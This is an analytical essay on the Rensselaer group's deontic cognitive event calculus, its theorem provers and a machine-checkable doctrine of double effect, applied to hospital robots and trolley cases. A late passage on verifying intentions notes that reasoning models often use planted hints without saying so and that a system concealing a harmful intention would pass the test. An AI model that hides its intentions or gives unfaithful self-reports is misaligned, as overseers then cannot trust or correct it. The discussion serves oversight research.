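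The talk proposed separate structures for intentions, like those for beliefs. It also proposed defining knowledge as justified true belief whose content is derivable in the main structure. It left soundness and completeness theorems for more operators to future work.

Obligation was harder because of its condition, and the solution, which the slides label "sort of", was to define it:

O(a, φ, ψ) as B(a, φ) → K(a, I(a, ψ))

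An agent thus has a duty if its believing the condition implies that it knowingly intends the action. This makes R14 true almost by definition, but it turns "ought" into a description of what the agent is disposed to intend. Because the arrow is the ordinary conditional, a robot that doesn't believe there is a fire has both a duty to unlock the doors in case of fire and a duty to keep them locked in case of fire. A robot that notices a patient's pain but forms no intention to relieve it has no duty to do so.

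## The theorem provers and the cost of proof

A robot needs a program to apply the rules of DCEC, and the Rensselaer group has used several. Some check a proof that a person has written, which is quick. Others have to find the proof, and with a logic as expressive as DCEC, nobody can say in advance how long the search will take or whether it will end.

### Proofs written as programs

In NDL, a language Konstantine Arkoudas invented, a proof is a program, and running the program checks the proof. Bringsjord and colleagues published such a proof of the theorem from the alarm example, with a line for each supposition and each inference. When the program runs, NDL prints the theorem. If a line relied on a formula that had not been assumed or proved, NDL would report an error instead. NDL doesn't search for anything, so the work grows only with the length of the proof.

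According to RAIR Lab's *Slate*, students in RPI's introductory logic course have used NDL since 2005 together with Slate, a program that displays arguments and counterexamples as diagrams.

Athena, also by Arkoudas, combines a programming language with an interactive proof environment. The group recommended the prover Vampire and the model finder Paradox to give overseers automated help while using such a system. An overseer could sketch an argument about withdrawing life support, leave the routine steps to Vampire, and use Paradox to look for a counter-model when a step looked doubtful.

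### SNARK, Talos and ShadowProver

A robot can't wait for a person to write its proofs, so it needs a program that finds them. For first-order logic, the group mostly relied on SNARK, a prover from the research institute SRI. *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000) describes it as a tool for artificial intelligence and software engineering that can handle large sets of assertions. Programmers can also attach special-purpose procedures to it. For example, ordinary arithmetic code can calculate a dose, so the prover doesn't have to derive it from axioms about numbers. NASA's Amphion system used SNARK to assemble software from components.

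SNARK has no rules for "knows" or "ought". RAIR Lab's *Computational Reasoners* lists two provers that add them. Talos is a Python program built on SPASS, another first-order prover, and the lab offered it as a web service. ShadowProver, which the lab has produced in Lisp and Java versions, runs on the user's own computer and calls SNARK. Both programs leave first-order reasoning to an existing prover because programmers have spent decades making such provers fast. However, it is difficult to give these provers a problem about knowledge and duty without distorting it.

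### Two rejected translations

In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu and colleagues consider two simple ways of doing this and reject both.

One method is to treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate. This is the fastest, since the prover needs no changes, but it produces the contradiction about the detective, the knife and Moe.

The other is to describe the whole proof system of the modal logic in first-order logic. Formulas become terms, which are names for formulas, and "if", "and" and "knows" become functions that build longer names out of shorter ones. A predicate T marks the formulas that are provable. Modus ponens then becomes an axiom:

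∀x∀y ((T(x) ∧ T(implies(x, y))) → T(y))

This blocks the detective's contradiction. "Moe is the owner of the knife" is now a named formula marked T, so the prover can't swap the two names unless an axiom permits it. The method is accurate but slow. A first-order prover has efficient built-in methods for handling "and", "if" and equality, but they don't apply here because these words are now function symbols. The prover has to reconstruct each small step by searching through axioms like the one above. The 2006 procedure for checking the hospital example with "any standard" prover was a small version of this method, adequate for a dozen formulas.

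A third option is to translate the operators' possible-worlds definitions into first-order statements about worlds. In *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2022) tested translations of this general kind on a library of first-order modal problems and found the approach reliable and successful with state-of-the-art provers. So a translation can be accurate without being impractically slow, at least for the logics in that library. But this approach requires a definition of truth for every operator, which DCEC lacks. By rejecting possible worlds, the group gave up a ready-made way to use fast provers.

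### How shadowing works

ShadowProver alternates between a first-order prover and the modal rules. The 2019 paper demonstrates the method on a small fragment of DCEC and sorts formulas into three levels:

- Level 0: purely propositional formulas, such as Rainy.
- Level 1: formulas with predicates or quantifiers, such as Sleepy(jack).
- Level 2: formulas with modal operators, such as K(a, t, Sleepy(jack)).

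SNARK can handle levels 0 and 1. Shadowing a formula to level 1 means replacing its modal parts with plain propositional symbols. The same part always gets the same symbol, and different parts get different ones. The program then runs a loop:

1. Shadow the premises and the goal.
2. Ask SNARK for a proof of the goal's shadow from the premises' shadows. If it finds one, stop.
3. Otherwise, return to the original premises and add what the modal rules allow, including whatever each agent can work out from its own beliefs.
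4. If this added nothing new, report failure. If it did, go back to step 1.

The printed definition of shadowing replaces every part of a formula above level 1 with a symbol. Read literally, it would turn "the nurse knows P, and Q" into a single symbol, because the conjunction contains a modal operator, and SNARK could no longer extract Q. RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* avoids this problem by replacing only the atomic modal formulas, those that begin with a modal operator.

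The 2019 paper includes a small example. John believes that he is happy, and he believes that he is smiling. The goal is to prove that John believes he is happy and smiling. The shadows of these three formulas are unrelated symbols, s₁, s₂ and s₃, so SNARK can't derive s₃ from the other two. The program then reasons within John's beliefs, where "happy" and "smiling" are ordinary formulas that together imply "happy and smiling". It adds John's belief in the conjunction to the premises. The shadow of this new premise is s₃, so the second round succeeds immediately.

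### The detective again

The contradiction about the knife came from putting "Moe" in place of "owner(knife)" inside the detective's knowledge. With times left out, the premises and their shadows are:

| Premise | Shadow |
|---|---|
| K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) | s₁ |
| ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) | ¬s₂ |
| Moe = owner(knife) | Moe = owner(knife) |

SNARK can still swap the two names wherever they occur, but they don't occur in s₁, which is a single symbol. Nothing connects s₁ with s₂. The shadows are all true if s₁ is true, s₂ is false and Moe owns the knife, so the first round yields no contradiction.

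The program then expands the premises by adding Killer(owner(knife)), since whatever the detective knows is true (rule R4). In the second round, SNARK can replace owner(knife) with Moe and correctly derive Killer(Moe). This doesn't contradict ¬s₂, because s₂ stands for the detective's *knowing* that Moe is the killer. To derive s₂, the program would need K(a, Killer(Moe)), but the detective doesn't know who owns the knife.

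Further rounds won't change this, as a model with two possible worlds shows. Suppose that in the actual world Moe owns the knife and is the killer, while in another world that the detective can't rule out, Larry owns the knife and is the killer. The detective knows that the owner is the killer, since this is true in both worlds, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer, since this is true in only one. All three premises are true in this model, and the rules for knowledge and belief used here never lead from truths to a falsehood in it.

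If the detective finds a receipt with Moe's name on it, a programmer can add K(a, Moe = owner(knife)). The expansion step then works within what the detective knows, where swapping the names is valid, and adds K(a, Killer(Moe)). This contradicts the second premise, as it should, because the detective now knows that Moe is the killer.

### Soundness and completeness

A prover is sound if everything it proves follows by the rules of the logic, and complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. Govindarajulu and colleagues call their algorithm a sketch and leave proofs of both properties to future work. They also put off comparing the algorithm's performance with that of other provers, saying that a direct comparison is impossible because no similar system exists for DCEC. They plan to isolate fragments of the logic on which a comparison would be fair.

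For formulas like the detective's, soundness is easy to believe. If SNARK has a proof that uses s₁, one can put the original formula back in place of s₁ throughout, and the result is still a proof. Quantifiers that reach into a modal operator are another matter. Consider three premises about R2's ward:

- ∀x (Moans(x) → B(r2, t, Pain(x))): R2 believes that any patient who moans is in pain.
- ∀x (B(r2, t, Pain(x)) → Permissible(morphine(x))): it is permissible to give morphine to anyone R2 believes to be in pain.
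- Moans(h1): patient H1 is moaning.

It should follow that morphine is permissible for H1. But if the plain symbol s replaces B(r2, t, Pain(x)), as the lab describes, the x inside it is lost. The shadows become ∀x (Moans(x) → s) and ∀x (s → Permissible(morphine(x))). H1's moaning then implies s, and s implies that morphine is permissible for every patient in the hospital.

If the program keeps the x by writing s(x), then s is an ordinary predicate and SNARK may swap names inside its brackets, which shadowing was supposed to prevent. Programmers can restrict which names may go there, and a working prover may well do so. But the published sketch doesn't specify such a restriction, and a soundness proof would need one.

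Completeness looks harder. The expansion step adds consequences without regard to the goal, and there are infinitely many to add. Someone who believes P also believes "P or Q" for every Q, and in DCEC goes on believing it at every later moment. A program has to leave out nearly all of these consequences, and the proof might need one that it left out. It is also unclear which rules a completeness theorem should cover. In the small calculus that accompanies the 2019 sketch, the only rule for combining beliefs is resolution, which cancels a formula in one belief against its denial in another. John's two beliefs contain no denial, so the printed rules can't produce the result in the paper's own example, although the full DCEC rule for belief can.

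The overseers may also have trouble reading the output. ShadowProver's modal steps follow rules that a person could inspect, but SNARK supplies the steps between them, using resolution rather than the natural deduction the group insisted on in 2006. Govindarajulu and colleagues still require a reasoner to explain itself in "a verifiable and understandable manner", and say that their algorithm meets some of their requirements. In the RAIR Lab's summary of the algorithm, a successful search simply returns "true".

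### Later reasoners

A prover called MATR came closer to the original ideal of readable proofs. It uses small specialized programs to build natural deduction proofs step by step, then draws the result as a diagram. The Rensselaer lab developed it with John Licato's laboratory in Indiana. *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, by Fowler, Thieme and Licato, used it with the cognitive event calculus, the ancestor of DCEC. In the paper's example, a robot guarding a school laboratory gets rid of a would-be thief by claiming to have given the key to the building's secretary. To complete the proof, MATR needed a rule that leads from an intention to the corresponding action, which is missing from the paper's printed list of rules. DCEC assumes the same step. According to RAIR Lab's *MATR*, development has since moved to a laboratory at the University of South Florida.

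*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) introduced ShadowAdjudicator for beliefs that are likely but not certain. In one of the dissertation's examples, a driver at a green light sees another car accelerating toward a red light, judges it highly likely that the car will run the light, and waits. ShadowAdjudicator works with an inductive version of DCEC. It supplements ShadowProver, which *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) still uses for strict deduction.

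ShadowProver also does the reasoning for Spectra, the planner in Slowik's 2025 robot. According to the setup instructions in the RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* repository, the prover needs Java 8, released in 2014, and may not work with newer versions. This is normal for research software, but a hospital would want more robust software in a robot that works with patients.

### Searches that may never end

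The 2019 sketch assumes a first-order prover that returns a proof if there is one and otherwise reports failure. No such program can exist, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every formula whether it is provable. A complete prover will eventually find any proof that exists. If there is none, it may search forever, so a long search without a result doesn't establish that there is no proof.

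DCEC contains first-order logic and so inherits this problem, as *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* acknowledges. The event calculus makes it worse by assuming that no relevant events occurred beyond those recorded, so a "yes" to one question can depend on a "no" to another. Programmers can rewrite this assumption as ordinary formulas in restricted cases, but in general a prover is no longer guaranteed to find even the positive answers.

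In practice, the theorem prover has to stop after a set time, and the effect on safety depends on whether the robot needs a proof or the absence of one before it acts. Under the 2006 rule, it needs a proof that the action is permissible, so an unfinished search keeps it from acting. The group's later test for double effect counts an action as not forbidden when a certain formula is *not* provable. An unfinished search does not establish that, but if the program treats it as if it did, the robot goes ahead. A robot that searches for only ten seconds would then miss a prohibition that takes eleven to derive. Such a robot becomes more permissive when its processor is slow or when irrelevant rules in its memory lengthen the search.

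Model finders offer limited help with DCEC, although a counter-model would show that no proof exists. A model of the shadows shows only that SNARK can't find a proof in the current round, and the next expansion could still supply the missing premise.

### How good the replies are

The Rensselaer group has answered the objection in several ways since 2006. One reply is that ethical codes are small. This helps with routine queries, which are probably most of what a robot handles, but even a small theory can be undecidable. A hospital robot would need arithmetic, and no program can always decide whether a given statement follows from the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a theory of adding and multiplying whole numbers.

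Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that, once the domain was known, programs could already reason quickly enough over the estimated maximum of four million formulas for the code, general truths and site facts together. They cited work by Friedland and colleagues from 2004. The group's own published runs are far smaller. Its trolley simulations used fewer than forty formulas, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many, and took about a second. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017) tested a meeting room that tracks its occupants' beliefs. In one task, a person left the room and missed a change to the goal for a set of three blocks. When he came back and acted on the old goal, the room pointed out the difference. This took 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays and several calls to ShadowProver and Spectra. That is fast enough for a conversation,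 but slow for catching a falling patient. Peveler and colleagues say that the work scales to larger numbers, but RAIR Lab's *Spectra* lists scaling to large domains as a difficulty.

Provers have become faster, as the group predicted. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of continuous development of Vampire, the prover that Bringsjord and colleagues had recommended. But ShadowProver benefits only if it can call such a prover. Govindarajulu and colleagues listed connecting ShadowProver to other provers as future work, and the lab's repository still installs SNARK.

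Stored proof patterns seem to be the most practical of the replies. The proof takes eight steps to get from R2's belief that a patient is in pain to its giving her the drug, and these steps are the same for any agent, condition and action. A programmer can store them as a procedure in a language like Athena and fill in the details each time, without any search. A faulty pattern doesn't affect soundness, because the system checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. But patterns only speed up finding proofs, and don't help show that a prohibition *doesn't* follow, which the double-effect test requires.

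The 2017 paper expresses cautious optimism because researchers in software verification and formal physics routinely cope with undecidability. Engineers verifying a chip can let a prover run over the weekend, then restate the problem and try again. The comparison is fair for overseers at their desks, who can do the same, but a robot holding a syringe doesn't have the time.

Another response is to give up some expressive power. The logic in the 2006 hospital example was decidable, and the group moved to DCEC because it wanted quantifiers, times and beliefs about beliefs. Rozek and Bringsjord (2024), in *Spectra*, note that planning research often sacrifices expressiveness for efficiency instead. A ward has a limited number of patients, drugs and relevant times, so programmers could replace "every patient" with a list of names and make the first-order part decidable. This seems worthwhile for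 a robot that hands out medicine, although programmers would still have to limit the modal expansions, and the robot would need a new list whenever someone was admitted.

### While the robot waits

The last resort is to suspend the robot and hand the question to its overseers. They can't decide an undecidable question either, but unlike a prover, they can add a missing premise or amend the code.

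In the meantime, a robot that has lifted a patient halfway from her bed to a chair must not freeze. It would need a fallback for each stage of its work, and the overseers would need to obtain a proof in advance that each fallback is permissible. While R2 waits for a verdict on a painkiller, for example, it could stay with the patient, monitor her breathing and call a nurse.

The question can also go out of date while the robot waits for a proof. If R2 starts looking at 8:00 for a proof that it may give the drug at 8:05, a proof that arrives at 8:07 is useless. A nurse may have given the drug at 8:03, in which case a second dose could be dangerous. The robot therefore has to recheck its premises before acting, which also takes time.

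The number of such questions matters because the 2006 method requires a proof for every meaningful action. If a robot performs a thousand of these actions in a shift and its prover settles 99 percent of them, the overseers get ten calls a shift from that robot alone. They could reduce the calls by running the long searches before the robot starts work and storing the proofs. On the ward, the robot would then only have to check that a stored proof fits the patient in front of it. In situations nobody had foreseen, the hospital would still need a person on call who can answer before the patient comes to harm.

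## The doctrine of double effect as a computable test

The doctrine of double effect concerns actions that do both good and harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a merely foreseen side effect of bringing about a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual medical example is giving a dying patient morphine that may shorten her life. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned this principle into conditions that a program can check.

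They had several reasons for choosing it. The doctrine combines a concern for consequences with a concern for duties and intentions. Intentions also matter in criminal law. And in a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues, people's judgments about a series of dilemmas followed the doctrine, whatever their ethical views. The paper concludes that the doctrine "in a sense rises above" the debate between ethical theories. A utilitarian would disagree, since the doctrine can permit one action and condemn another with the same consequences. The argument from Hauser's experiment is also weakened by work the paper itself cites, in which Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human. So people may apply the doctrine to each other without wanting robots to follow it.

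### The clauses

The test takes an agent a, an action α, a time t, a situation σ and a horizon H, which is the last moment whose effects count. Γ is the set of background formulas. The function μ(f, y) gives the value of state f at moment y, and γ is the amount by which good must exceed harm. A good effect is the start of a state with positive value or the end of one with negative value, and a bad effect is the reverse.

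| Clause | Requirement | What the prover must do |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | fail to prove a formula about the agent's duties |
| F2 | The net utility is greater than γ. | prove it |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect. | prove it |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | fail to prove that it intends any of them |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one. | prove it for every pair |
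| F5 | The agent would rather not be in the situation. | nothing, because the 2017 version omits this clause |

The formulas do not always match the English beside them. A note to F3a adds that F2 should still hold when unintended good effects are not counted, but the formula for F3a omits this requirement. The requirement is sensible because it stops an agent that intends only a trivial benefit from relying on larger ones to outweigh the harm.

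F1 has a more serious slip. In DCEC, an action is forbidden when the agent has a duty not to perform it, O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The preprint's formula for "not forbidden" is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

An action meets this condition when the premises cannot be used to prove that it is *not* forbidden. Pushing someone off a bridge therefore passes if the premises are consistent and imply that pushing is forbidden, because they cannot also imply that it isn't. If overseers add an axiom that giving aspirin is permissible, giving aspirin fails, because the premises now imply that it is not forbidden.

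Either of two one-sign changes would repair the formula. Deleting the ¬ before O lets an action pass when there is no proof that it is forbidden. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ requires a proof that the action is permissible, which was the group's standard in 2006. The gloss fits either version. The first seems more likely to be the intended one, because F3b also accepts the absence of a proof, but the second would be safer. The version in the IJCAI proceedings has the same gloss, scenarios and run times as the preprint. The run times and results don't show which formula the program used. If the premises imply nothing about whether an action is forbidden, it passes under both the printed formula and the version without the extra ¬.

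DCEC cannot express the test as a whole, because the test's definition refers to what is provable. An overseer can ask whether R2's action complies with the doctrine, but DCEC has no formula for "the nurse knows that R2's action complies". The group planned to add one.

### How averted deaths enter the sum

F2 requires the action's total value, computed as in the group's work on virtue ethics, to exceed γ:

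Σ from y = t+1 to H of ( Σ μ(f, y) for states started − Σ μ(f, y) for states ended ) > γ

In the group's trolley simulations, "P is dead" has a value of −1 for any person P, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2. In one case the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3.

Switching starts the state "P3 is dead", which contributes −1 at every moment. It doesn't end the state "P1 is dead", because P1 is alive when the agent acts. The sum is negative, so switching fails. Since no state has a positive value, an action can pass F2 as printed only by bringing someone back to life.

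The paper doesn't explain how the sum counts the deaths that the agent averts. One could treat a prevented state as if the action had ended it. Each moment then contributes 2 − 1 = 1, which is above the threshold. F3a needs the same adjustment, because otherwise saving P1 and P2 doesn't count as a good effect that anyone could intend.

Another way to compute F2 is to simulate each case with and without the action and compare the results, as the group did. Suppose the program counts the moments at which each person is dead, with a horizon of 10. The trolley moves one position per moment, P1 is at position 4, and P2 is at position 5. Without the action, P1 is dead for seven moments and P2 for six, a total of thirteen. The switch is at position 3 and P3 is three positions along the side track, so if the trolley is switched, P3 dies at moment 6 and is dead for five moments. Switching therefore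 gains 13 − 5 = 8.

These methods can give different results. If only P1 were on the main track, switching would save one person and kill another. Treating prevented deaths as ended gives 1 − 1 = 0 at each moment, so switching fails the test. Counting moments gives 7 − 5 = 2, so switching passes merely because P3 dies a little later. The paper remarks that the number of people on the main track doesn't matter as long as it is greater than one, which suggests a plain count of deaths.

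The paper claims that a longer horizon yields a stronger version of the doctrine. That is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more effects, but F2 can become easier to pass because later benefits can make up for an early harm. The paper also allows an infinite horizon, but then the sum for switching grows without limit, and F2 needs a different formula.

F2 also makes the test unsuitable for checking everything a robot does. The paper considers requiring all of an agent's actions to comply. A robot that rolls down an empty corridor and harms nobody would then fail, because the action's net utility is zero.

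### What counts as a means

The event calculus has no way to express that one effect is a means to another, so the group defined this by a procedure:

1. List the terms in the bad effect. For dead(P3) there is only one, P3. For a state such as married(jack, sister(mary)), the list is jack, sister(mary) and mary.
2. Remove every formula in Γ that contains a term on the list.
3. See whether the good effect still follows. If it no longer does, the bad effect was a means to it.

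The paper's example is a stone that breaks a window. The window would not break without the stone, so the throw is not a side effect.

Step 2 of the printed definition contains a mistake. ⊗(Γ, θ) denotes the formulas in Γ that contain no term in θ, which is exactly the set the prover needs, but the definition subtracts this set from Γ. This leaves only the formulas that mention P3 and removes those describing the trolley, the tracks and the laws of motion. The remaining formulas are not enough to prove that P1 would have died, so using P3 to stop the trolley would not count as using P3 as a means. The group reports the opposite result, so its program presumably used ⊗(Γ, θ) itself.

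The procedure removes the person and not just the death, which matters because of the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley could argue that only the man's body was a means, since the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived. This excuse would work if the procedure removed only his death. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of the doctrine that counts against any choice that involves directly intending to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the harm is intended. Removing the person gives a similar result.

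It also removes too much. If P3, standing on the side track, had phoned in the warning about the trolley, nobody would have known to throw the switch without P3. P3's death would then count as a means of saving the others, although the death did nothing to save them.

The paper calls the definition "far from perfect" and notes that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. In a hospital, both effects usually involve the same patient. Suppose that R2 gives H2 a painkiller that slows her breathing at 8:06 and relieves her pain at 8:10. To test whether the slowed breathing was a means to the relief, the prover removes every formula that mentions H2, including the one recording that R2 gave her the drug. The relief no longer follows from the remaining formulas, so the slowed breathing counts as a means and the painkiller fails F4. The procedure suits trolley problems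 because the harm and the benefit affect different people, but it seems to fail for most medicine, including the morphine case often used to explain the doctrine.

The result can also depend on how a programmer groups the facts into formulas. If the programmer joins "P3 is on the side track" and "the agent throws the switch" with ∧ in a single formula, removing P3 also removes the switching, so the test counts P3's death as a means. The test doesn't count the death as a means when the same two facts are written as separate formulas.

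### Switching and pushing

In the pushing case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto the main track at position 3. This stops the trolley and kills P3.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | passes | fails |

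The simulations supplied the figures for F2, and ShadowProver verified F1, F3a and F3b for both cases in a total of 0.57 seconds. If each moment lasted a second, the program would have approved the switching in less than three seconds, just before the trolley reached the switch.

Both actions pass every clause except F4, which only switching passes. The formula for switching includes the trolley and the two tracks but not P3. When the prover removes P3, the trolley still turns onto the side track, and P1 and P2 still survive, so P3's death is a side effect. The formula for pushing, push(P3, track1, 3), includes P3. Without P3, nothing blocks the trolley, and it hits P1 at moment 4. P3's death therefore counts as a means, and pushing fails.

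These verdicts match the ones people usually give, but the group simulated only two of the 19 trolley problems that Hauser and colleagues used.

### What people supplied by hand

The program worked from a finished description. People had written down where everyone stood, how the trolley moves, what each action does, the value of a death and the threshold. They had also given the agent a duty to save P1 and P2:

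O(I, now, σ_trolley, ¬∃t Holds(dead(P1), t) ∧ ¬∃t Holds(dead(P2), t))

Here "I" is the agent. It knows the situation and believes that it has this duty, so the rule that turns duties into intentions (R14) yields an intention to save the people on the track, as F3a requires. The paper says that ideally the agent would derive the duty from more basic premises, but defends giving it the duty directly by pointing out that experimenters also tell human participants to save the people on the track. That is fair for a simulation of an experiment, but a robot on a hospital ward would have to work out whom it ought to save.

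The agent has no duty to P3, and nothing in Γ forbids killing. If the overseers had included the rule "never kill anyone", switching and pushing would both have failed a corrected F1, and the other clauses would not have mattered. The doctrine can settle such a case only if the ethical code does not already forbid the actions in question, so whoever writes the prohibitions must anticipate where the doctrine should apply.

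F3b had little effect either. The agent's only relevant intention came from its duty, and DCEC has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends the means. The program therefore found no intention to harm P3 even when the agent deliberately pushed P3 in front of a trolley.

### Intentions an overseer can read

The group also wanted to apply the test to systems built without DCEC. According to the paper, this is possible for any architecture, including deep neural networks, if the system exposes "a few parameters". Those turn out to be its intentions and its prohibitions. (The paper's formula for a prohibition has the same extra ¬ as F1.)

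The test depends on an agent's intentions as well as its behavior. In one example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. That car fails F3b and the other passes, although an observer would see no difference between them.

Knowing what a system values isn't enough to determine what it intends. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it because they know they are unlikely to succeed. The paper suggests that intention depends at least on utility and the perceived probability of success, but leaves open how it arises from them.

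A black box, which only takes in percepts and produces actions, is therefore impossible to verify. An overseer could ask it what it intends, but would then be relying on its honesty. A system whose beliefs and intentions anyone can inspect is at the other extreme. The paper requires at least a "gray box", between these extremes, and sketches two systems that might qualify.

One is a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal. People give it the goal, so they know what it intends. The paper counts one effect as a means to a later one if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. This definition is too broad because the two actions need not be connected. For example, R2 might be able to change a patient's bandage only because a sedative has made her drowsy. If R2 then waters the plants, her drowsiness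 counts as a means to healthy plants.

The other system chooses actions to maximize expected reward when it can't observe everything that matters. The paper proposes dividing each state into separate variables, to distinguish good effects from bad ones, and adding explicit goals. Engineers would have to design the system this way from the start.

The large language models that now control many software agents are much closer to black boxes. Such an agent receives a goal in its instructions, but an overseer needs to find out whether the model has adopted that goal and no other. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it is a self-report, and experiments have found that reasoning models often use a hint planted in a question without mentioning it. Researchers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity associated with particular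 concepts, such as deception. As of late 2026, no such method produces a complete list of what a model intends.

F3b holds when there is *no* proof that the system intends a bad effect, so it is reliable only if Γ lists all the system's intentions. Each omission makes the test easier to pass. A car that likes killing dogs passes if it conceals this or if its engineers fail to notice it. For neural systems, treating an unknown intention as a failure would be safer, but hardly any current model could then pass.

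### Triple effect and self-sacrifice

In some trolley problems, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would return and kill the people there if it did not first hit someone on the loop. Many philosophers think that switching is permissible even here, but F4 rules it out because the people on the main track would not be saved without the person on the loop. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for such cases. It allows an agent to use a harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend the harm.

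*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* claims that its version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through the clause about means (F4). This reverses the relation, since triple effect is more permissive and dropping F4 would give something like it. But dropping F4 would also permit pushing a man in front of a trolley in the bridge case, because pushing fails no other clause. To distinguish the loop case from the bridge case, the logic would need a better account of what a person who pushes someone intends.

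People also tend to think better of someone who jumps in front of the trolley than of someone who pushes another person, but the original test treats the two alike. In their 2019 paper on theorem proving, Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a modified doctrine, DDE*, that allows a harm to be a means if the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. The agent must know this of itself *as itself*, the kind of self-knowledge marked by the star in DCEC*.

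The exception also fixes a flaw in the original procedure. Suppose R2 pulls a patient out of a fire and damages its arm, which has some negative value. To test whether the damage was a means, the prover removes every formula that mentions R2, including the one that records the rescue. It can then no longer derive the rescue, so any harm to a robot counts as a means to whatever the robot achieves. Under DDE* the rescue is permissible, but only if nobody else gets hurt. If R2 also bruises a nurse on the way out, the bad effects are no longer confined to R2, and the damaged arm is again enough to rule out the rescue.

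DDE* also changes other clauses so that the agent must *believe* that the action is not forbidden and that its net utility is high enough. This seems right for deciding whether to blame someone, since people act on what they believe. It is less suitable for a safety check, because a robot with a mistaken belief about its own prohibitions would pass.

### The clause about regret

The informal doctrine also requires that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act. The group took this condition from a 1988 article by the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian, but left it out of the 2017 test because it depends on counterfactual reasoning.

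Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied it in their 2018 paper on counterfactuals, by splitting it in two:

- C5a: the agent desires that the current situation be different.
- C5b: the agent believes that in a different situation it would not perform the action.

The different situation has to offer at least one action that is not forbidden and has no negative effects. With ↪ for the counterfactual "if", and Θ for the claim that the agent is in such a situation, C5b becomes

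B(I, t, Θ ↪ ¬happens(action(I, α), t+1))

They derived both conditions for the trolley dilemmas from axioms about situations and from common knowledge about how agents behave. Agents are assumed to perform only actions that are not forbidden and, outside a dilemma, to choose one with only positive effects. The conditions therefore follow more from assuming that all agents are decent than from examining a particular agent's attitudes.

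C5a took about 0.78 seconds and C5b about 8.4, several times as long as the rest of the test. In the worst case, the program has to try every subset of the premises to prove a counterfactual. Fifteen premises have 32,768 subsets, and the 39 formulas of the switching case have about 550 billion.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also tried the method on 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises. For each problem they built a counterfactual that their theory counts as true, an ordinary conditional with an impossible conclusion, and a counterfactual with an impossible conclusion:

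| Formula | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | 2.5 s | 11.1 s |
| Ordinary conditional with an impossible conclusion | 0.17 s | 0.34 s |
| Counterfactual with an impossible conclusion | 19.7 s | 120.7 s |

The ordinary conditional is quick to prove because its "if" part is false. The impossible counterfactual can't be proved, and the program spends most of its time on searches that end without a proof.

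The program can't always determine whether a set of premises is consistent, so it looks for a contradiction within a fixed time limit and assumes there is none if it doesn't find one. A contradiction that takes too long to find can therefore make a false counterfactual provable. The definition was already too permissive, as in the case of the officer and the empathetic robot, so a robot could meet C5b because the program had kept convenient premises rather than because the robot would really have acted differently.

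### Two versions in logic programming

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia made the doctrine computable before the Rensselaer group did. They used answer set programming, in which people write rules and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support. They wrote a simplified event calculus in this form and added a model of causality to reason about an agent's ethical responsibility, deliberately avoiding counterfactuals. They tested the result on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect.

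Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also used logic programming, but with counterfactuals. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, they used counterfactuals to identify means, while the Rensselaer group needed them for the clause about regret. A test of this kind checks whether the good effect would still have come about without the harm. It gives the right answer for H2's painkiller, since the drug would have relieved her pain even if her breathing had not slowed. In the pushing case, the result depends on which harm one imagines removed. P1 and P2 would have died without the collision, but they would still have lived if P3 had somehow survived it.

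Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise Pereira and Saptawijaya's work but object that both rival systems are extensional (they have no intensional operators) and therefore open to contradictions like the one about the detective and the knife. They also argue that propositional models like Pereira and Saptawijaya's are not expressive enough, because the doctrine needs quantifiers, including quantifiers over utilities.

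Neither objection makes much difference to the two trolley cases. The contradiction arises only when someone has two names, and the group's main definition of "means" assumes that everything has at most one. The paper gives a more complicated version for cases where that assumption is false. F4, the only clause that separates switching from pushing, depends on where the trolley goes and not on what anyone knows or intends, so a logic program can represent it too.

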